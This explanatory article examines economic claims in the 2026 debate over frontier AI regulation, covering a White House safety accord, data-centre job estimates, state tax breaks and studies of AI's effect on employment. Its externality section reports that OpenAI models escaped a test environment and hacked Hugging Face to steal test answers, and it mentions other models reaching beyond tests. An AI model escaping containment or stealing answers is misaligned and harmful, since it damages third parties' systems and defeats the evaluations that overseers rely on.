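# Are AI oversight, jobs and growth compatible? The economic claims in the debate over frontier AI regulation

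## What does it mean to say that AI oversight is compatible with jobs and growth?

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six American technology companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary agreement on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and governments, investors and campaigners disagree about how closely outsiders should check the companies' work. Much of the disagreement is economic. Opponents of safety rules expect them to reduce jobs and growth, while many supporters say a country can have safety rules along with jobs and growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who made this argument at the meeting: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict.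 Safety is how trust is earned."

Besides Huang, the signatories included the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), xAI (Elon Musk) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under an order he signed the same day, federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks of every company that trains and deploys frontier models. First, the company monitors its models, during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure that they do not hack into other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third,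 an independent outside auditor checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached beyond the test environment. The text's opening also shows an economic motive. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg made the same point at the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and Amodei said that with the president's help "we can win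 safely".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks its word, and apparently no obligation to publish an auditor's findings or to accept an auditor that the company has not chosen. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, took the signing as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Because the accord gives nobody the power to hold back a product, it could coexist with almost any rate of growth, which makes it a weak test of Huang's sentence.

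### Four claims in one slogan

People who say that oversight and prosperity go together may be asserting any of these:

- AI brings large numbers of jobs and large economic gains.
- Oversight costs little.
- Oversight makes the gains from AI larger, because it prevents accidents and earns trust.
- Oversight is worth having even where it slows growth.

Huang's remark at the White House is about trust, but he has also repeatedly made the claim about jobs. In *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Pushes Back on AI Job-Destruction Fears*, Mujtaba reports his forecast of hundreds of thousands of new jobs and trillions of dollars for the American economy. In a June interview with Fortune (2026), Huang said AI computing was vital to bringing factory jobs to the United States. He could be right about either trust or factory jobs and wrong about the other.

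Some invented figures show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that AI without oversight would add $100 billion a year to a country's output. A safety law then costs $1 billion in staff time and auditors' fees (the compliance cost) and another $4 billion because useful products arrive late. If the law also adds $8 billion by preventing accidents and winning over hesitant customers, the country gains $103 billion, so the law pays for itself even though it is not especially cheap. If those benefits come to only $2 billion, the country gains $97 billion and the law has slowed growth. Whether the law is still worth having is then a judgement about values that growth figures can't settle. A government might want it because, for example, the accidents would have killed people, and deaths hardly affect measured output, or it might decide that the harm was too slight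 to justify losing $3 billion.

Low cost also proves little by itself. A rule that requires safety reports may cost very little, but it prevents no harm if nobody reads them. Nor can we infer the effect on employment from the $100 billion in the example, since the companies that earn it may need more workers than before or fewer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, writes that AI could greatly accelerate economic growth and that serious economic disruption is one of its main risks.

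Public argument tends to blur these distinctions. In July Huang told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity, and then that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would destroy half of American jobs. These are separate predictions that need separate evidence. If employment held up for a decade, we would have learned almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

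### Four economic ideas

An activity's gross jobs are the number of people it employs. Its net jobs are that number minus the jobs that people lost or left elsewhere because of it. If a data-centre site hires 1,000 electricians and 700 of them come from housing projects that then go unbuilt, the site has created 1,000 gross jobs and 300 net jobs. Announcements nearly always give the gross number.

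The counterfactual is what would have happened without the policy or technology being judged, and it is easy to overlook. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) argues that regulated industries do well and points to San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete under food-safety and labour rules. Kahn grants that the rules probably keep the number of restaurants down somewhat. The example shows that a regulated trade can flourish, but measuring how much the rules hold it back would require a comparison with the same city without them. Similarly, when a regulated industry shrinks, the rules may or may not be the reason.

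Productivity is output per hour worked, and over the long run it is the main source of rising living standards. If ten people in an accounting office work a combined 400 hours a week and prepare 800 tax returns, their productivity is two returns an hour. If new software doubles that to four, the office can prepare 1,600 returns with the same staff or 800 with half the staff. Productivity rises equally in both cases, but the number of jobs depends on how many more people want their taxes done at the new price.

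An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the market price. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, found a way onto the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own. Its staff did that work, and no OpenAI customer paid for it. Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, and it probably was. Still, the incident fits economists' usual argument for regulation, which is that a company that bears only part of the cost of its accidents has too little reason to prevent them. Trust may work in a similar way. If one developer's accident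 frightens customers away from all developers, the careful ones lose business too, so each company's interest in its own reputation may not be enough to prevent accidents.

### Disclosure, approval and pacing

"Oversight" covers outside checks that differ enormously in what they could cost.

Disclosure rules require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but let them decide whether to release a model. California and New York have passed such laws. The direct costs are mostly paperwork and the staff to do it.

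Under approval rules, a model must pass tests or gain permission before its developer trains it further or releases it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The main economic harm from approval rules is delay, which affects users as well as developers. Even without such a law, the Trump administration caused similar delays that summer. It used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, with few published rules to explain either decision. Kahn notes that the British government, prompted partly by the Fable episode, began studying how losing access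 to American frontier models would affect its economy. One worry was that even short delays could hurt productivity.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier models' capabilities without halting development. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Pacing could have a much higher economic cost than disclosure because it delays the benefits of the next models. The cost could also be fairly low if companies spend the extra months on work they would have had to do anyway, or if society is still absorbing the previous models. Evidence about the cost of one policy therefore doesn't establish the cost of the other.

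The White House accord calls for outside audits but not publication, and it contains no veto or speed limit, so it does not belong to any of the three.

Rules meant to protect jobs from automation differ from frontier safety rules. A law might, for example, forbid hospitals to let software read an X-ray unless a radiologist reads it too, solely to keep radiologists employed. Such a law restricts the use of AI and deliberately gives up some output to save jobs. A frontier safety rule governs how AI is built, and any effect on employment is a by-product. Local bans on new data centres are a third kind of rule, which stops construction work directly and doesn't make any particular model safer. Yet Sacks, in a July post that Axios reported, cited both data-centre bans and the push for federal approval of new models as examples of America "tying itself in knots". Anyone counting the jobs lost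 to "AI regulation" has to specify which of these rules they mean.

### The case for light rules

Sacks is the best-known advocate of light rules in Washington. An AI investor and formerly Trump's "AI czar", he now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He argues for what he calls "permissionless innovation", in which companies release products without asking first and government targets particular risks. Sacks accepts that AI brings large gains but makes three arguments against oversight. First, an agency that tested models (a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences) would create long queues. Second, China would not adopt the same constraints, so delay would give it the lead. Third, large developers want complicated rules because only they can comply with them, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks made this third argument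 as early as October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The argument from China gained support in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the best American models of the time in blind tests of front-end coding, and Sacks said that this was how America would lose the race. The episode supports a narrower claim, that American companies lose more business to delay when they have a close rival, because customers who can't get an American model can go elsewhere. But American rules can hardly have caused Kimi K3's success, since there was no federal approval law at the time and the ad hoc restrictions were only weeks old. A White House official offered a different explanation, accusing Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the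 outputs of Anthropic's model.

Investors have funded the case for light rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it backed a federal override of state AI laws even without an equivalent federal standard to replace them. By mid-October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, it had fallen well short of what that sum suggested. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had spent $28.4 million, held a little over $20 million together with its affiliates, and reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million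 donation after OpenAI staff protested. The fund spent $8.2 million opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who lost to a rival who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. These sums come from official filings, but Hashim and Irwin clearly welcome the fund's setbacks, and their explanation, that voters want regulation and money cannot change their minds, goes further than campaign accounts can show.

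Other investors worry more about public opinion than about legislation. Gavin Baker, speaking on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and put American leadership at risk. Huang similarly told Axios that overreaction in Washington could slow the adoption of AI, and that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". But in September, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported him saying that a company that feels out of control should pause or pace its work. Nvidia earns its money from the chips that run everyone else's models, so Huang has equally strong interests in people trusting AI and in nobody slowing it down. Trump publicly defended Huang in late November, and *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security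 concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes Huang as Nvidia's "reinstated" chief executive.

### The case for binding rules

Amodei is the most prominent executive on the other side. In his September essay, he argues that developers must slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI and the Hugging Face break-in showed how badly a group of AI agents can behave. He says that the pace of improvement must fall and that slowing down is worthwhile even if it requires some sacrifice. But he also says that companies need not give up commercial advantage or the American lead if they slow down together, a claim that depends wholly on that coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlines federal legislation to make his approach binding.

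Competition is the reason for wanting a law, or at least a government referee. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so each has reason to race even if all would prefer a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, a leading advocate of speed until the break-in, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

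Employees of the companies had made the same argument that month in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reprints the text with 1,224 signatures. The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time", that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing on its own, and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. One tally the same day found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It does not mention jobs or estimate what a slowdown would cost.

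This side has campaign money too. In July, Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Hashim and Irwin describe Public First as backed by Anthropic, and report that in October it gave another $3 million to a fund supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety. Two newer funds have also announced figures: $1.65 million in donations for Guardrails Alliance and $4 million in spending for Tomorrow Together.

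Anthropic therefore also has a large interest here. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Basu cites a leaked prospectus that sketched a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden frontier developers and spare smaller ones, with exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or a certain spending on training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark defended the company's support for California's law in a similar way in 2025. Such exemptions answer the complaint about startups, but not the complaint that a rule may favour a large company that has already built a compliance department over one that hasn't.

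### Critics of company-led regulation

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies and their manifestos, made a complaint similar to the second one after Amodei's September essay. Karpf wants more regulation but distrusts Amodei as an advocate for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he portrays Amodei as sincere, but as someone whose proposals all happen to suit Anthropic and who would drop any that stopped doing so.

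Karpf's best argument is about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit in banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them, under threat of heavy fines. An evaluator without that backing depends on the company's goodwill, and probably on its money. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn will sooner or later apply to join them. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will most likely come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

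Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself isn't quite right, because the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies and the November one asks for legislation. But the objection about pay and independence would still hold under a new law unless that law also settled who hires the evaluators. The objection is stronger against the White House accord, under which the company appears to pick its own auditor and keep the findings private. If safety is profitable because it earns trust, as Huang argues, customers need some reason to believe the audit.

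## How many jobs does building AI create?

Huang's forecast of hundreds of thousands of jobs is about building AI, so we can check it separately from the layoffs that companies blame on using AI. He repeated the claim on Fox Business in late August 2026, after Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates warned of mass unemployment. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'* (Fore, 2026) quotes him listing chip plants, computer plants and "AI factories", his name for data centres, and saying that "hundreds of thousands of jobs are being created as we speak". Huang accepted that other jobs will disappear, so his number counts jobs created without subtracting jobs lost.

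A year earlier he had predicted that the skilled trades would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year". A workforce that doubled every year would be 32 times its original size after five years, so that prediction is unrealistic if taken literally. The figure of hundreds of thousands is more plausible.

### Goldman's 319,000

The most useful recent estimate comes from two Goldman Sachs economists, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs. They find that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction employment (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Their June estimate was 212,000.

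This example uses invented numbers to show how a trend comparison produces such a figure. Suppose the trades that do most data-centre work employed 3 million people in 2022, and construction employment as a whole has since grown by 4 percent. At that rate, those trades would now employ 3.12 million people. If they actually employ 3,439,000, the excess is 319,000.

The 319,000 figure is an excess, not a count of people working on data-centre sites. It includes the effect of anything else that raised employment in the same trades after 2022, such as work on factories or power lines. It also includes people who switched from other building work, such as housing, and who add nothing to net jobs in construction.

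It is hard to tell how much of this switching has happened. *Data centers dominate construction's latest economic reports* (Obando, 2026) found that data-centre building was strong in July while other private projects were weak. Data centres may have taken workers from those projects, or the weakness may have left workers available. *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (NAHB, 2026), from the American home builders' association, gives some support to the second explanation. Construction job openings fell in August, while data-centre construction was 46 percent higher than a year earlier. If other builders were losing workers to data centres, we would expect them to have more vacancies.

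Goldman's figure leaves out the chip and computer plants that Huang also mentioned. But *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* (Sen, 2026) found that essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing was in four industries tied to data centres, utilities and related infrastructure. Huang therefore looks about right on gross jobs. The net number of jobs is smaller, but probably not tiny while the rest of construction stays weak.

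He is also right about the trades. Virginia has the world's largest data-centre market. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, cites an electrical workers' union whose apprenticeship courses grew from 300 to 500 trainees within several years. A fully trained electrician there can make about $56 an hour.

### Construction crews and permanent staff

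Meta is building a $10 billion data centre in El Paso, Texas. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports the project's published figures of more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction and more than 300 once the centre is running. The ratio is about 13 to one, but it compares temporary jobs with lasting ones. Both can be measured in job-years, where one job-year is one person's work for one year.

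Converting jobs to job-years requires an assumption about how long construction takes. JLARC reports that a single building usually takes 12 to 18 months and a whole campus can take five years or more. Suppose El Paso takes three years and the average crew is 2,000, half the peak. Construction then provides 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 job-years. The permanent staff provide 300 job-years annually, so they match that total after 20 years, the longest period over which data-centre companies usually plan their costs. If construction takes five years instead, it provides 10,000 job-years, and the permanent staff need 33 years to match it.

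The permanent jobs therefore matter more than the 13-to-one ratio suggests. Even so, both groups together provide only about 12,000 job-years in the three-year case, or about one for every $830,000 invested. Most of the money is spent on things other than these jobs. JLARC found that IT and mechanical equipment, mostly bought from suppliers outside the state, accounted for 68 percent of data centres' capital investment in Virginia, while construction accounted for 20 percent.

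The ratio of permanent to construction jobs also varies between projects. Amazon promises 750 permanent jobs and 2,250 construction jobs in northwest Louisiana. Temporary jobs can add up to a steady career as long as companies keep starting new buildings. Many construction workers in Virginia move from one data-centre site to the next without leaving the state.

### From one million jobs to 5.5 million

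Industry groups use much larger totals. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, commissioned PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which estimates that data centres supported 5.5 million American jobs in 2024.

PwC starts with about 1,005,000 direct jobs in the data-centre industry itself. It then adds indirect jobs at the industry's suppliers, and at their suppliers in turn. Finally, it adds induced jobs, which exist because the workers in the first two groups spend their wages in restaurants, clinics and shops.

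To estimate the indirect and induced jobs, PwC uses an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output. Economists write the table as a matrix, *A*. If customers demand extra output *f*, the first round of suppliers must produce *Af*, their suppliers *A*²*f*, and so on. The total is

*f* + *Af* + *A*²*f* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*,

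where *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. In an economy with a single industry that spent 40 cents of every dollar on inputs, the sum would be 1 / (1 − 0.4), so each dollar of demand would lead to about $1.67 of output. Treating households as one more industry, which sells labour and buys groceries, brings in the induced effects. Finally, multiplying each industry's output by its number of jobs per dollar turns output into employment.

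For 2024 this method gives about 2,779,000 indirect and induced jobs from running data centres and 1,711,000 from building and equipping new ones (capital spending). Adding the direct jobs brings the total to 5,495,000, or 5.5 for each direct job, a ratio called the employment multiplier. This ratio is a poor estimate of how many jobs are added when a data centre hires one more technician, because the total includes builders and equipment makers while the direct jobs include only the industry's own workers. Without capital spending, the multiplier is 3.8.

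The details fit Huang's picture less well than the headline total does. Between 2023 and 2024 the total rose by about 781,000, but direct employment rose by only 300. Capital spending accounted for 78 percent of the increase. Construction makes up 3.7 percent of the indirect and induced jobs, roughly 166,000, while services such as health care, catering and office administration make up 56 percent. These are not all AI jobs, since data centres also run email, websites and ordinary business software.

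The result depends on the assumption that idle workers are available to fill the new jobs. PwC acknowledges that its model ignores supply constraints and price changes, so a company that needs an electrician always finds one at the going wage, without taking that person from another employer. Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that input-output models therefore estimate gross jobs, counting every opening at a data centre as a new job for the region.

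In a slump, with many electricians out of work, that may be close to the truth. But when most people already have jobs, employers bid up wages and take staff from one another. If half the people in the 1,711,000 jobs from capital spending would otherwise have worked elsewhere, the net gain is about 856,000 jobs. If nine in ten would have, it is about 171,000. PwC says its figures represent activity the industry supports, not activity newly created, so they don't measure how many jobs would vanish without data centres. Amazon's statement to Newsweek that its data centres "supported" more than 270,000 American jobs last year needs the same caution.

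Researchers can better estimate net jobs by comparing places that gained a data centre with similar places that did not. One such study, by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that in areas that received their first large data centre, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications over the first decade, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also found lasting local gains, with construction effects stronger in the short run. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, finds that methods that allow for displacement typically produce smaller job effects than input-output models.

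Local comparisons also have a weakness, because they count a technician who moves in from the next state as a gain and leave out a new job at a distant server factory.

### Virginia's figures

Virginia is a useful check on PwC's figures because the state has made its own estimate. PwC credits data centres with 201,100 jobs there in 2024. JLARC estimates 74,000 a year, just over 1 percent of the state's employment, based on average spending in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Construction accounts for 59,000 of those jobs and operations for 15,000. Both figures include jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. JLARC concludes that the industry must keep growing for Virginia to keep the same benefit.

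The different dates explain part of the gap, since JLARC expected its averages to understate the figures for later years. The choice of model explains little, because JLARC's analysts at the University of Virginia also used input-output software, from the same supplier as PwC's. Their 74,000 is therefore a gross figure too.

The definition of the industry matters far more. PwC finds 49,000 direct jobs in Virginia, excluding construction. JLARC estimated that just over 8,000 people, including contractors, worked full time in data centres in fiscal 2023. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives 9,395 for fiscal 2025, as reported by the companies that claim the state's main tax break. PwC's figure is five times as large because it counts data-centre services wherever firms provide them. It includes an entire official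 category that also covers data processing and web hosting, plus parts of neighbouring IT industries. The jobs PwC counts are real, but most are evidently outside the data centres that the state's figures cover.

### What the tax breaks cost per job

Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Official figures from Virginia and Georgia can be used to calculate the cost of these exemptions per job in several ways, and the results differ by a factor of 100.

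| What the calculation divides | Cost per job |
|---|---|
| Virginia: cost of the exemption by all added jobs, including construction and suppliers (JLARC) | about $11,900 |
| Georgia: net state cost by the jobs that auditors attribute to the exemption | $42,646 |
| Virginia: companies' tax saving in fiscal 2025 by all their direct jobs | about $207,000 |
| Virginia: the same saving by direct jobs added that year | about $1.2 million |

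The first figure comes from JLARC's estimate of 84 jobs per $1 million, compared with 58 for the average Virginia incentive. Cardinal News (2026) used such comparisons to argue that the state should be wary of scrapping the exemption. The last two figures use the $1.94 billion that companies reported saving, and they leave out construction workers and suppliers. The $1.2 million figure is the least fair, because much of the saving went to replacing or expanding equipment at sites that already had staff.

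A better calculation excludes data centres that would have come anyway. Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) estimates that 70 percent would have come without the state's tax exemption. WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* gives the gross totals behind the Georgia estimate, 28,350 jobs in construction and 5,471 in operations. The auditors credit the exemption with 30 percent of each, or 10,146 jobs in total, most of them in construction. The state gave up $474.2 million in tax and got back $41.5 million from the extra activity, a net cost of $42,646 per job.

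Virginia's officials assume that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, compared with 30 percent in Georgia. If Georgia's figure applied in Virginia, JLARC's 84 jobs per $1 million would fall below 30 and the cost per job would at least triple. Georgia's figure seems more believable to me for established markets, because JLARC relied partly on company representatives, who have an incentive to call a tax break essential. But Virginia does compete with neighbouring states, all of which offer exemptions.

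The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) rejects the word "subsidy" because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. On that view, there is no subsidy per job to calculate. The exemption may also pay for itself. Virginia's tax department estimates that state and local governments collect 1.7 times what they forgo over five years, about two thirds of it in local taxes, while JLARC finds that the state alone recovers 48 cents on the dollar. According to News From The States, 14 states do not report what their data-centre tax breaks cost, so the public there can't make even these rough calculations.

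### Which jobs could a frontier safety rule affect?

Rules on electricity, land and tax affect data centres far more directly than frontier safety rules do. In Georgia, the auditors' report found that electricity makes up three quarters of a typical centre's operating costs and is the most important factor in choosing a site. Companies consider tax exemptions only after drawing up a shortlist. A local ban can stop a project outright. Fortune (2026) reports that Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked the $550 million conversion of a closed mill. She then signed a separate law denying data centres state tax incentives.

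A disclosure rule gives a developer hardly any reason to cancel a data centre. An approval rule that delayed one model by a few weeks would probably not change construction plans much, because a data centre takes at least a year to build and can serve other models and customers. Long or unpredictable delays could have a larger effect if they made investors doubt that a new data centre would earn back its cost.

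Pacing could have a larger effect. Developers that expected to train fewer or smaller models might order fewer chips and data centres. Construction workers would be affected first, since their jobs depend on new orders, while technicians in finished centres would go on running existing services. Remote areas might lose more than cities because, as JLARC notes, they can compete for data centres that train models, which need not be near customers, but not for most other kinds.

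If a pacing law removed a tenth of the 319,000 jobs in Goldman's estimate, the gross loss would be about 32,000 jobs. The net loss would be smaller if some of those workers found other building work. The tenth is only an illustration, and a strict law could remove more. But these jobs are also at risk without a pacing law. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports Goldman's view that the economic boost from infrastructure spending could peak by early 2027.

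## Is the use of AI adding or removing jobs?

Using AI could affect far more jobs than building it, because many more people work at a computer than have jobs connected to data centres. Economists have been looking for an effect on employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How the same technology can add or remove jobs

Labour economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers and answers colleagues' questions, and software may take over the first task but not the others. In this model, AI changes employment in three ways. It does some tasks in place of people. It makes products cheaper, so customers buy more of them or have money left over for other things. It also creates new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot has written.

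An invented example shows why AI can either add or remove jobs. Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day at $50 a page, and their pay is the only cost. AI doubles their output to 20 pages each, and competition halves the price to $25. The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price.

- If the elasticity is 1.5, demand rises from 1,000 pages a day to about 2,830, and the work needs 141 translators.
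- If the elasticity is 0.5, demand rises to only about 1,410 pages, and 71 translators can do it.

In general, when productivity rises by a factor of *A* and the elasticity is *ε*, employment changes by a factor of *A* to the power (*ε* − 1), so it grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The threshold is higher when pay is only part of the price. If pay makes up half the price of a page, doubling productivity cuts the price by only a quarter, and the elasticity must be about 2.4 for all 100 translators to keep their jobs.

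Total employment may not fall even when translation jobs are lost. Customers who used to spend $50,000 a day on translation now spend about $35,400. At the translators' old rate of $500 a day, the $14,600 they save would pay for about 29 jobs elsewhere, as many as translation lost. This is the main reason economists don't expect automation to reduce total employment. But the new jobs may be in nursing or plumbing, which translators can't do without retraining, or customers may spend their savings on things that need few workers.

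Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives examples of weak demand. Four checkout kiosks and one attendant can replace four cashiers, and shoppers don't buy many more groceries as a result. Hand-weavers lost work and pay after the mechanised loom spread. But Tawil also quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless".

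AI may reduce the number of jobs in customer service. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a large call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent. If customers called no more often than before, the centre would need 13 percent fewer agents.

### Young workers in American payroll data

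The best-known evidence that AI is removing jobs comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse these records for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far language models could help with or take over an occupation's tasks. They then compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

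Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier, meaning that employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. About half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs.

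Companies hired fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but young workers already in those occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and base pay has barely diverged.

Anthropic publishes figures on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them together with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly work with the model. High interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this difference, so it points to AI in particular.

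Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give several reasons for doubt. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. That may mean that graduates have had separate troubles since the pandemic, or that AI is best at the textbook knowledge they bring to a first job. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. The researchers estimate that young workers' relative position fell by 30 points from its 2020 peak, and that 13 of those points were a reversal of the boom.

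National data raise a more serious doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. In their plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute part of the mismatch to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, and note that separate government records show a pattern broadly like theirs.

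SIEPR cites two papers that found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. With extra controls, the decline among young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024, when AI models were much better and more companies used them. AI is therefore a more likely cause of the recent widening than of the original drop.

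### The occupational mix and the Danish records

To look for disruption across the whole labour market, the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, measured how much the share of workers in each occupation changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It compared this with similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, these shares have changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI has stayed steady. An update from April 2026 again found mostly stability.

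The researchers say that this method would detect a large effect but might miss a small one. The ADP figures show how small the effect on total employment could be. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of that sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample.

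Both American studies rely on estimates of what AI could do in each occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked workers whether they and their employers used it. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covers 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

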